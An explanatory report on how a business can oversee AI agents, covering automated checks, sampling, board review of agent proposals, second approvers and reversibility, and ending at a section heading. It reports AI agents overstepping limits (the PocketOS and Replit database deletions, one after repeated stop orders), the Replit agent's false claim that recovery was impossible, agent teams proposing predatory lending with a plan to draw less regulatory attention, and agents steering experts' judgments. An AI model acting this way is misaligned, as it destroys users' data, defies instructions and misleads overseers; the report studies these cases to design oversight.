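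Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything else the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and resubmitted the same actions. The checks missed 8–26 percent of the forbidden actions, down from 67–92 percent, and blocked fewer permitted ones. A stronger model for the check did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions. However, the added sentences were complete and correct, and an ordinary user's instructions may not be.

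The type of command explains much of the gap between these results and the 89 percent in Anthropic's study. A reviewer can recognize a clearly dangerous command in any project, but neither a person nor a model can tell whether deleting a colleague's old files is wrong without knowing whether the user wanted to keep them.

The retailer should give the rules in its existing authority table to whatever checks the orders. Ordinary code can handle the checks that only need a calculation, such as whether a quantity is more than twice the usual amount or a price is 10 percent above the last invoice. An AI model can handle questions that need some reading, such as whether a supplier's e-mail justifies an unusual order. The check also needs access to the retailer's other open orders, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge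 an action may lie outside it. For example, an order for 300 cases of water looks reasonable on its own, but not if the retailer ordered another 300 from a different supplier an hour earlier.

### Approving plans and rules

Claude Code's users rejected plans thirteen times as often as single commands. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work at a level users probably care about. But a user may reject a plan without having found an error, because they prefer a different design or have changed their mind. Anthropic didn't plant errors in any plans, so we can't tell from its data whether people catch more mistakes by reviewing plans than by reviewing commands.

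Developers already make most planning decisions themselves and leave most execution decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the person's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

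Planning in this sense is much narrower than Anthony's strategic planning. Choosing how to fix a bug is usually an operational decision, even though it comes before the commands that carry it out. The split also describes what people do, not necessarily what they should do, and it depends on how a model interpreted the sessions. Claude still made about 30 percent of the planning decisions. It took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions. The plans that most needed a person's review may therefore have led to the most unsupervised work.

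New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be paying as much attention as before but saving it for moments when something seems wrong.

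For the retailer, approving a rule means examining, for example, the formula for when to reorder cleaning products. The purchasing director can run the formula on last year's sales to see whether it would have left the shelves empty or the warehouse full. An hour of this testing could improve thousands of orders. The director also has to check later that the agent is following the formula.

A rule that only requires the agent to ask still leaves a person to decide each case. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. A retailer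 that sends every unusually large order to a buyer should also tell the buyer what would justify refusing one.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Sampling requires a record of what the agent did and why. OpenAI, for example, keeps detailed logs of its own coding agents' activity. A buyer at the retailer could draw 60 random orders a week from such a log and spend ten minutes on each. The sample has to include orders that neither the agent nor the automated check flagged, since any unnoticed fault would be among them.

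Suppose 0.5 percent of orders are normally bad, and the retailer investigates whenever the buyer finds two or more in a week's sample. This would cause about two false alarms a year. If a fault raised the share of bad orders to 5 percent, the retailer would detect it in the first week about 80 percent of the time. At £300 per bad order, such a fault would cost about £11,500 a week, so finding it early matters much more than correcting the few bad orders in the sample.

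These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the buyer recognizes every bad order in the sample. The retailer could measure how many the buyer catches with seeded tests, in which deliberate errors are placed among real orders, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

A buyer has to recalculate the quantities to find a fault that adds 5 percent to every order. One order for 42 boxes instead of 40 looks reasonable, but the fault becomes apparent when 60 orders are all slightly too large.

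### What review costs the retailer

Even at three minutes an order, rather than the five estimated earlier, checking all 40,000 orders would take 2,000 hours a year and cost £60,000 at £30 an hour. If 0.5 percent of the orders are bad and each loses the retailer £300, the total loss is also £60,000, so the retailer would break even only if its buyer caught every bad order. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the buyer's checks would save £8,160. An automated check that caught 89 percent would save £53,400.

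Both catch rates come from coding and are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for grocery orders. The table also uses the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate from the early version of auto mode and leaves out the cost of the software.

| Form of review | Staff hours a year | Staff cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order, three minutes each | 2,000 | £60,000 | £8,160 |
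| Check every order automatically; a buyer spends 20 minutes on each one blocked | 112 | £3,400 | £53,400 |
| Sample 60 orders a week, ten minutes each | 520 | £15,600 | Up to £4,680 from the sampled orders, plus any faults found early |
| Approve 600 changes to terms and rules, an hour each | 600 | £18,000 | Unknown; depends on how many orders a bad rule would affect |

The automated check would block about 337 orders a year, or roughly one a day. More than half of those would be bad, compared with one in 200 of all orders, so the buyer would have a good reason to read each one carefully. The £53,400 saving depends on the buyer never overruling a correct block, and on the check working as well on orders as auto mode did on clearly dangerous commands. If the check missed 81 percent of bad orders, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, it would save only £11,400, though that might still be more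 than it cost.

Having a buyer approve every order would make sense if mistakes were more common or more expensive. Three minutes of a buyer's time costs £1.50. If the buyer catches 13.6 percent of bad orders, the check pays for itself only when the expected loss averages more than about £11 per order. For these orders, it averages £1.50. But if the £60,000 Christmas toy order had a one-in-ten chance of leaving the retailer with £20,000 of unsold toys, the expected loss would be £2,000, and the purchasing director could reasonably spend a whole day on it.

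## Reviewing strategic proposals

The purchasing director could spend a whole day reading one of the six strategic proposals the agent drafts each year and still learn little. Suppose the agent proposes moving half of the retailer's purchasing, about £10 million a year, to one supplier. It predicts a saving of £400,000 a year and ranks three candidates by price and delivery record. Before any director opens the proposal, the agent has decided that the problem is cost, which suppliers to consider, what evidence to collect and which option to put first. The board can still reject the proposal, but if it approves, it may have had almost no influence on the decision.

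### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Often one party has the first and another has the second. For example, a company's board has formal authority over its top executives, but the executives may dominate the board and may themselves rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

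In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first. At least one project would do serious harm, so neither wants to pick at random. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, they pick the best project for the organization. If only the subordinate succeeds, they recommend their own favorite, and the superior's best response is to rubber-stamp it, because a blind choice could be much worse.

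Let *B* be the value of the best project to the superior, *E* the chance that the superior learns enough to identify it, and *e* the chance that the subordinate learns enough to recommend something. The subordinate's favorite is worth, on average, a share *α* of *B* to the superior. Before the cost of investigating, the superior can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose the best purchasing plan is worth £1 million to the retailer, the agent has a 90 percent chance of learning enough, and its favorite plan is worth 70 percent as much as the best one. A director with a 20 percent chance of being well informed can expect £704,000, and the agent has real authority 72 percent of the time. If the director raises that 20 percent chance to 60 percent by investigating, the expected value rises to £852,000, and the extra £148,000 would pay for a lot of investigation. If the agent's favorite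 were worth 95 percent as much as the best plan, the same effort would gain only £58,000.

So the more a director trusts the agent, the less reason they have to check its proposals. But the director needs an estimate of *α*, and approving proposals without investigating them won't provide one.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An agent can make this worse by producing a sixty-page paper in minutes, the evening before a meeting. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI work arrives in such volume and at such speed that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more agents. They also expect misaligned goals to be harder to spot in high-level decisions than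 in narrow tasks. Their argument is a forecast about AI companies, not a measurement, but it fits Aghion and Tirole's model.

The model also gives a reason not to supervise closely. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a busy superior can sometimes do better than an attentive one. This matters for human staff, but an AI agent presumably searches just as hard whether or not a director plans to check its work. The retailer still has to account for the delay and staff time that review takes, but it can probably ignore lost initiative.

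Aghion and Tirole note that even a poorly informed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. The retailer's board could, for example, refuse to consider any supplier whose audited accounts are missing from the proposal.

### How far experts follow an agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent does the calculations and the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, tested this assumption on 50 professionals who estimate the effects of policies from data. Each worked with Claude Code to evaluate a fictional cooperative's farm advisory service, then recommended either extending it to every farm or closing it.

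*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts faced, each with two defensible answers. They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for existing differences between farms or compare how the farms changed over time. They also had to decide whether to include all members or only those enrolled in the service, and whether to give large farms more weight than small ones.

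For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer the analyst's agent would favor, and the agent then openly argued for it. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent's view was assigned. Herdagdelen and colleagues compared analysts whose agents favored opposite answers to the same question, so differences in the analysts' own opinions should have roughly evened out.

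On the four choices, analysts picked the answer their agent favored 86 percent of the time. A coin flip had decided which answer the agent favored, so analysts who ignored their agents would have matched it about half the time.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. More often, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, which happened on 77 percent of the choices. On 39 percent of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about the alternative.

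The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent could stay neutral on the last question and still determine much of the answer beforehand. The retailer's agent may do the same by choosing to compare suppliers on price and delivery record but not financial health.

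Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. If a board asks its directors to write down their reasons, they may likewise present the agent's reasons as their own.

The analysts acted reasonably in following the agent, since both answers were defensible and someone without a strong view can adopt a competent colleague's. The study doesn't show whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along. Either way, the cooperative did not get the independent judgment it might have thought it was getting. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, but they are working on their own projects and often know what they want. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at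 most two years' experience in analysis.

The study also used only one task, synthetic data, and an agent instructed to argue for one side. But agents can favor certain options without such instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned view chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

People will also follow AI advice toward a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI advisor about personal matters such as choosing a fitness tracker. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 86.8 percent of participants called one version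 of the misleading advisor helpful and 78.9 percent called the other helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral advisor. Choosing a fitness tracker in an experiment is very different from choosing a supplier, but a director shouldn't assume that an agent's proposal is sound because it seems helpful.

### How well AI judges strategy

Directors would not necessarily decide better by themselves. Analyses done without AI for the farming study took a median of 90 minutes, and 55 percent had serious flaws in their methods or code, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. With AI, the median was 65 minutes and 6 percent had serious flaws. Banning agents from this work to protect experts' independence would probably make their opinions more independent but their analysis worse.

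*Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem. Some had no AI, some used GPT-4o, a general chatbot model from 2024, and some used Aristotle, a system of three AI assistants that guides managers in stating and testing a theory of how a business will create value. Expert judges rated the results. GPT-4o improved quality modestly but reliably. Aristotle did not improve quality on average, although experienced managers did better with it and did not become overconfident. Highly educated managers grew more confident without producing better strategies.

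Both AI systems raised managers' confidence overall, so a director's greater confidence after working with an agent is weak evidence that the strategy is better. The ratings are also limited, because experts judged how good the strategies looked and no one tested them in a business. GPT-4o is much weaker than the models companies use now, so the experiment may understate what current AI can add.

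Other research on judging business ideas is fairly favorable to AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites work by Csaszar and colleagues in which AI models matched entrepreneurs and investors at assessing new ventures. Doshi and colleagues found that a single AI evaluation could be erratic and biased, but that many evaluations combined were reliable. The retailer could run its agent on the same question twenty times in fresh sessions and combine the answers. That would average out random errors, but it wouldn't remove a tendency that all twenty runs share, such as the one behind the 91 percent figure.

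A shared tendency can weaken a strategy even when the advice is sensible. Boussioux and colleagues, also cited in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that working with AI improved the quality of people's solutions to creative problems but not their originality. If the retailer's competitors consult the same model, they may all drop the same slow-selling ranges or court the same supplier, which would then have little reason to offer a discount.

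Agents have had mixed results in judging their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents each proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted which would meet a set threshold and ranked them. They were not especially good judges of their own proposals, although their first choice matched the auditors' more often than a random pick would have. But in TasteVal, another 2026 test of research judgment, an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

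*Beyond Black Boxes* also reviews the work of skeptics such as Sako and Felin, who argue that AI can't extrapolate to an unprecedented future because it relies on historical data. This limit is real, but people share it to some degree, as Cisco's executives did in 2000.

### Adding approvers

Organizations often require a second signature on important decisions. In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations in which a project needs every evaluator's approval with ones in which any evaluator can approve it alone. One evaluator might pass 30 percent of bad proposals and 90 percent of good ones. Two such evaluators who judge independently and must both agree would pass 9 percent of the bad proposals (0.3 × 0.3) and 81 percent of the good ones (0.9 × 0.9).

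But suppose both approvers rely on the same agent-written paper, and it doesn't mention that the supplier lost two large customers last year. If the first approver misses this, the second probably will too. The share of proposals that both pass is then

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share that one approver passes and *ρ* is the correlation between their judgments, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree.

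| Who must approve | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 90% |
| Either of two independent approvers | 51% | 99% |
| Both of two independent approvers | 9% | 81% |
| Both, with the same paper and a correlation of 0.8 | 26% | 88% |
| Both, always agreeing | 30% | 90% |

Suppose half of the retailer's six proposals a year are bad, a bad one loses £200,000 and a good one gains £200,000. A second independent approver would then add £72,000 a year. If that person spent 70 hours on each proposal at £60 an hour, the work would cost £25,200 a year, leaving a net gain of £46,800. A second approver who only read the agent's paper for two hours per proposal would cost £720 a year but, with a correlation of 0.8, would add only £14,400. This shorter review would still be worth the cost, but its benefit is much smaller than the board is likely to assume.

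Adding approvers can also do harm. If a good proposal gained £2 million and a bad one still lost £200,000, the second independent approver would cost the retailer about £414,000 a year before wages, because rejecting one good proposal would lose more than stopping several bad ones would save. This is a good reason to let the commercial director approve small trials alone.

Giving two approvers separate AI assistants doesn't make their judgments independent if both assistants run on the same model. Herdagdelen and colleagues' results suggest that the approvers could each have a long, apparently private discussion with their assistant and both adopt the same view from the model.

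### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could read every supplier contract in an hour, which no director will do. But the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop was a poor check on the shopkeeping agent, and larger teams of agents have a different problem.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consultancy problems based on US enforcement actions against companies, and two were software projects. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics in all twelve.

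In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 recognized that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Its proposal included a plan to attract less attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

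Part of the reason was the division of labor. Agents responsible for web searches or financial projections focused on those jobs and did not consider the whole problem. Some agents did raise ethical concerns by e-mail, but others ignored them or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent, so it is not a fixed property of teams. Shen and colleagues studied agents developing a proposal together rather than one agent reviewing another's finished work. Still, a reviewing agent's objections should go straight to the directors, who may never see them if they go to the agent that wrote the proposal.

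The wording of the first agent's paper could also sway the second agent. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a study using a game in which players pay to uncover prize values before choosing a basket of prizes. In the study, misleading defaults and suggestions influenced AI models more than people. The retailer should therefore remove the recommendation and the ranking before giving the evidence to a reviewing agent.

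A person should choose the reviewing model. *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents usually wrote software that relied on their own maker's AI, and that AI models asked to design an evaluation system tended to appoint their own model as judge. If a proposal is about buying AI services, the proposing agent and the reviewing model may both lean toward their makers' products. Similarly, *Value leakage* found that Claude models gave lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than a competitor. A reader who reanalyzed the data disputes this example, partly because AI companies carry different risks.

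An AI reviewer is most useful for raising objections that a person can check, such as that the proposal omits a contract clause or counts a saving twice. Its overall verdict deserves less weight, at least until the retailer has enough results to know how often such verdicts are right.

### Reviewing the supplier proposal

The board should write down the question and its criteria before reading the agent's recommendation. It would consider more options if it asked how to save £250,000 a year without emptier shelves than if it asked whether to move half its purchasing to a particular supplier. The criteria might include that stores could keep trading if the supplier stopped delivering for two weeks, and that the retailer could return to its old suppliers within three months. If the agent raised the idea itself, the company secretary can give the directors a two-line summary and hold back the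 full paper until they have written down the question and criteria.

Each director also writes down a first preference before consulting the agent, as KIberblick recommends. Directors may still switch, since the analysts often did so even after taking a side. But the board will see the change, and the other directors can ask what new fact caused it.

The agent then sets out at least three rival options, including staying with the current suppliers, and makes the best case for each. It must also argue as strongly as it can against the option it prefers. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest something similar, though it is unclear how much this reduces deference.

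Some models may not argue convincingly for the other side. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested whether changes in context could reverse AI models' recommendations in twenty business scenarios. It compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which developers use to instill values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version's recommendations were much harder to change, even for legitimate reasons. On Park's measure, reversing a model that picks one option 99 percent of the time takes a shift about three times as large as reversing one that picks it 90 percent of the time. Better prompts can't fully solve this because the AI company sets the limits during training.

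The retailer can run a rough version of this test by giving the agent the same evidence twice, once with a statement that cash is short and once with a statement that empty shelves drove customers away last winter. If the agent recommends the same supplier equally strongly both times, either that supplier is better in both situations or the agent is giving little weight to the retailer's needs.

Meanwhile, a reviewer who has not seen the agent's paper reads the supplier's accounts, phones two of its customers and asks the warehouse manager how long current stock would last. Deliveries are worth £10 million a year, so two weeks without them would leave the retailer short of about £385,000 of goods. The reviewer writes down a view, then reads the paper and lists the points of disagreement. The reviewer should not have a savings target, for the same reason that Zillow needed someone without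 a buying target.

To review the proposed three-store trial of own-brand products, it would be enough to use written criteria, read the agent's case against the trial and call a store manager.

Finally, the board records its decision, the options it rejected and who suggested them. Without seeing one another's forecasts, the agent, the reviewer and each director add their own, for results that somebody can check later. Suppose the agent gives a 90 percent chance that the move will save at least £250,000 in its first year, and the reviewer gives 60 percent. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the move saves less than £250,000, the agent scores 0.81 and the reviewer 0.36. If it saves at least that much, they score 0.01 and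 0.16.

One result is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. Five forecasts for each of six proposals would give the retailer 30 a year, although several about the same supplier may all be wrong for the same reason. Rejected proposals are harder to learn from because a company sees results only from what it tries, whereas *rTaste* attempted every experiment, including the ones the agents ranked last. Some forecasts should therefore be checkable whatever the board decides, such as whether the supplier will still have its three largest customers in a year.

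## Making decisions reversible and staging those that are not

Even after a careful review, the retailer's board may approve a supplier that turns out to be unreliable. The damage will depend on how easily the retailer can go back to its old suppliers, and most of the preparation for that has to happen before anyone signs the contract.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, popularized a distinction between two types of decisions in the company's letter to shareholders for 2015. Type 1 decisions, or one-way doors, are consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, so a company should make them slowly and after wide consultation. Type 2 decisions, or two-way doors, can be reversed, so individuals or small groups with good judgment should make them quickly. Bezos worried that large companies use the slow process for both types and end up taking too few risks.

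He mentioned the opposite mistake only in a footnote, where he wrote that companies that habitually rush their Type 1 decisions go extinct before they get large. If so, the companies that survive to give advice are the least likely to have made that mistake. It deserves more attention where an AI agent makes hundreds of decisions a day.

A more recent letter from Amazon describes a two-way door as one that people can go back through with "few (if any) ramifications". Many business decisions fit neither type, because a company can reverse them only partly, at some expense, or with someone else's help.

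### Four questions about undoing a decision

To find out how reversible a decision is, an overseer can ask who, if anyone, can undo its effects, what that would cost, and whether someone will notice a mistake in time. The table applies these questions to mistakes that the retailer might make on its agent's advice or that the agent might make by itself.

| Mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | At what cost? | Will someone notice in time? |
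|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a supplier's record | Yes, with a backup | The data manager | An hour's work | Probably, when the next order fails |
| Signing a bad three-year contract | Partly | The retailer, if the contract or the supplier allows it | An exit fee and the cost of switching back | Perhaps not for months |
| Running out of a product that regular customers rely on | Partly | The customers, who may now shop elsewhere | Discounts to win them back | Slowly, as sales fall |
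| Dismissing a good buyer | Partly | The buyer, who may have a new job | Back pay and lost trust among staff | Only if someone looks into the case |
| Paying one supplier early as a favor | The payment, but hardly the precedent | Other suppliers, who may now expect the same | Awkward negotiations | When the next supplier asks |
| Sending one supplier's prices to a rival | No | Nobody | No payment would help | Perhaps never |

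A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, can fix only the first of these mistakes. Fixing most of the others requires cooperation from people the retailer doesn't control, who may have no reason to give it.

### The PocketOS and Replit deletions

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted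 the live database in nine seconds with a single command to Railway's API, its interface for programs.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens did exist, but admitted the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume also had the same name in staging as in the live system. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately.

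PocketOS's recent backups were stored in the same volume as the original data, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

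Railway still had the data. It keeps separate off-site backups in case a data center fails, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive contacted Crane on Sunday and the company restored the data within 30 minutes. The deletion was reversible, but nobody at PocketOS could reverse it, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could. The restoration also came too late for the people who had come for their cars on Saturday.

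Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent. The thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for an off-site copy. Crane's complaint about the PocketOS deletion went viral, which may have helped PocketOS get its data back. A company that depends on its supplier's private backups can't be sure of getting its data back, or of getting it back in time.

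In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for business software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. By SaaStr's account, the agent got empty results from the database and responded by running commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters, but had no way to enforce this. SaaStr also hadn't realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data.

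The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr says the false report nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Staff should therefore have recovery instructions they can follow without asking the agent that caused the damage.

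Nobody had asked either agent to delete anything. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the first agent, and keeping the live database separate from the development one would have stopped the second, however badly they reasoned. Replit has since made that separation. Its *Data recovery* explains how customers can restore a live database to an earlier point, but Replit's Core plan keeps only seven days of history, so customers on that plan need another backup for mistakes they discover later.

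### What waiting is worth

When an organization can't make a decision reversible, it may be able to put it off until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who leaves wild land alone this year can still develop it next year, but developing it now destroys the wilderness for good. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analyzed business investment in much the same way. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent.

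Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building the factory now is worth a net $300, and the usual rule would be to go ahead.

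But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises, a plan worth $386 today. It gives up a year of sales, but it never gets stuck with an $800 factory whose widgets are worth only $550. Waiting is less of an advantage if the factory is cheap, because the firm has less to lose. Below a cost of $642, the lost sales outweigh the risk of a loss, and the firm should build immediately.

In general, suppose a project will turn out to be worth *X*, which may be negative, and that turning it down is worth nothing. Before subtracting any cost of waiting, the value of learning *X* first is

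$$E[\max(X,0)] - \max(E[X],0)$$

where *E* means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result if the firm learns *X* and then chooses. The second is the result if it has to choose now. The difference is never negative, but it can be zero, for example if the project would make money whatever happened.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, says the value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Boards easily forget the opportunity to learn. If a board postpones a decision until next month and asks nobody to find anything out in the meantime, the delay is probably a waste of time.

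Few investments are as irreversible as flooding a valley, but the reasoning also applies when only part of an investment would be lost. Pindyck counts hiring as partly irreversible because recruiting, training and firing are expensive, and notes that even new office equipment resells for much less than it cost. In simulations, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that under reasonable assumptions, irreversibility can make it best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

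### Should the retailer sign the contract?

The agent predicted that moving half of the retailer's purchasing to one supplier would save £400,000 a year. Suppose the reviewer thinks £300,000 is more realistic, or £900,000 over a three-year contract. The board sees a 70 percent chance of this outcome and a 30 percent chance that the supplier proves unreliable and the retailer loses £1.5 million over the three years in missed sales and emergency orders.

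The retailer could first run a two-month pilot, which would show whether the supplier is reliable. The pilot would cost £60,000, and losing two months of savings would reduce the possible gain to £850,000. Or the retailer could negotiate a clause that lets it cancel a bad contract at a total cost of £20,000.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now with no way out | 0.7 × £900,000 − 0.3 × £1,500,000 | £180,000 |
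| Run the pilot, then sign only if it succeeds | 0.7 × £850,000 − £60,000 | £535,000 |
| Sign now with the exit clause | 0.7 × £900,000 − 0.3 × £20,000 | £624,000 |

Without an exit clause, the pilot is worth £355,000 more than signing now. The 70 percent chance of success is an estimate, but the pilot would remain the better plan unless the true chance was above about 93 percent.

With the exit clause, the pilot is no longer worth running, because the retailer can sign the contract, find out whether the supplier is reliable, and leave if it isn't. If the clause cost more than £89,000, the pilot would be the better plan again.

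The £20,000 figure assumes that the retailer notices the trouble at once. If the £1.5 million loss built up evenly over three years, the retailer would lose about £42,000 a month. A retailer that took more than about seven months to notice and cancel would have done better to run the pilot. The clause is therefore worth much less if nobody is watching the deliveries.

The result of a pilot can also be wrong. A supplier that hopes to win £10 million a year of business will take good care of a trial customer, and one that serves five stores well may not cope with all the retailer's stores. If the result were right only 80 percent of the time, for reliable and unreliable suppliers alike, the pilot would be worth £326,000. Below about 66 percent, the retailer would do better to sign without a pilot.

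### Undo periods and backups

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave its API the same 48-hour delay as its dashboard, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains.

The retailer could delay the deletion of supplier records in a similar way. The ordering system should stop using a deleted record immediately but keep the data until the delay ends. If the deletion was a mistake, a buyer will then see orders fail while the record can still be restored. If the record kept working until the delay ended, nobody would notice the mistake until it was permanent. The retailer should also count the delay in working days, since 48 hours from Friday evening ends on Sunday evening.

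The system has to make clear that a deletion is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, describes seeing a deleted volume still on the list, assuming the command had failed, and repeatedly trying again. An agent might draw the same conclusion and look for a more drastic way to delete the data.

Delays can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer describes being unable to set up a service again because the old volume still counted toward the account's storage allowance. If the retailer allows anyone to skip the delay, it should be a person using credentials that the agent can't reach.

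An undo period covers only the actions its designers thought of. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported accidentally replacing a volume and then learning that the company's 48-hour undo period applied to deleted volumes, not wiped ones (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). Another customer lost bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Railway's delay on deleting volumes didn't help because the volume itself hadn't been deleted.

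The retailer therefore also needs recent backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. Restoring last night's copy would lose at most a day's orders, or about 110, while restoring a three-month-old copy like the one PocketOS had would lose about 10,000. Staff should practice restoring the data every few months to learn whether the backup works and how long the stores would have to manage without the data.

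### Starting small and committing in stages

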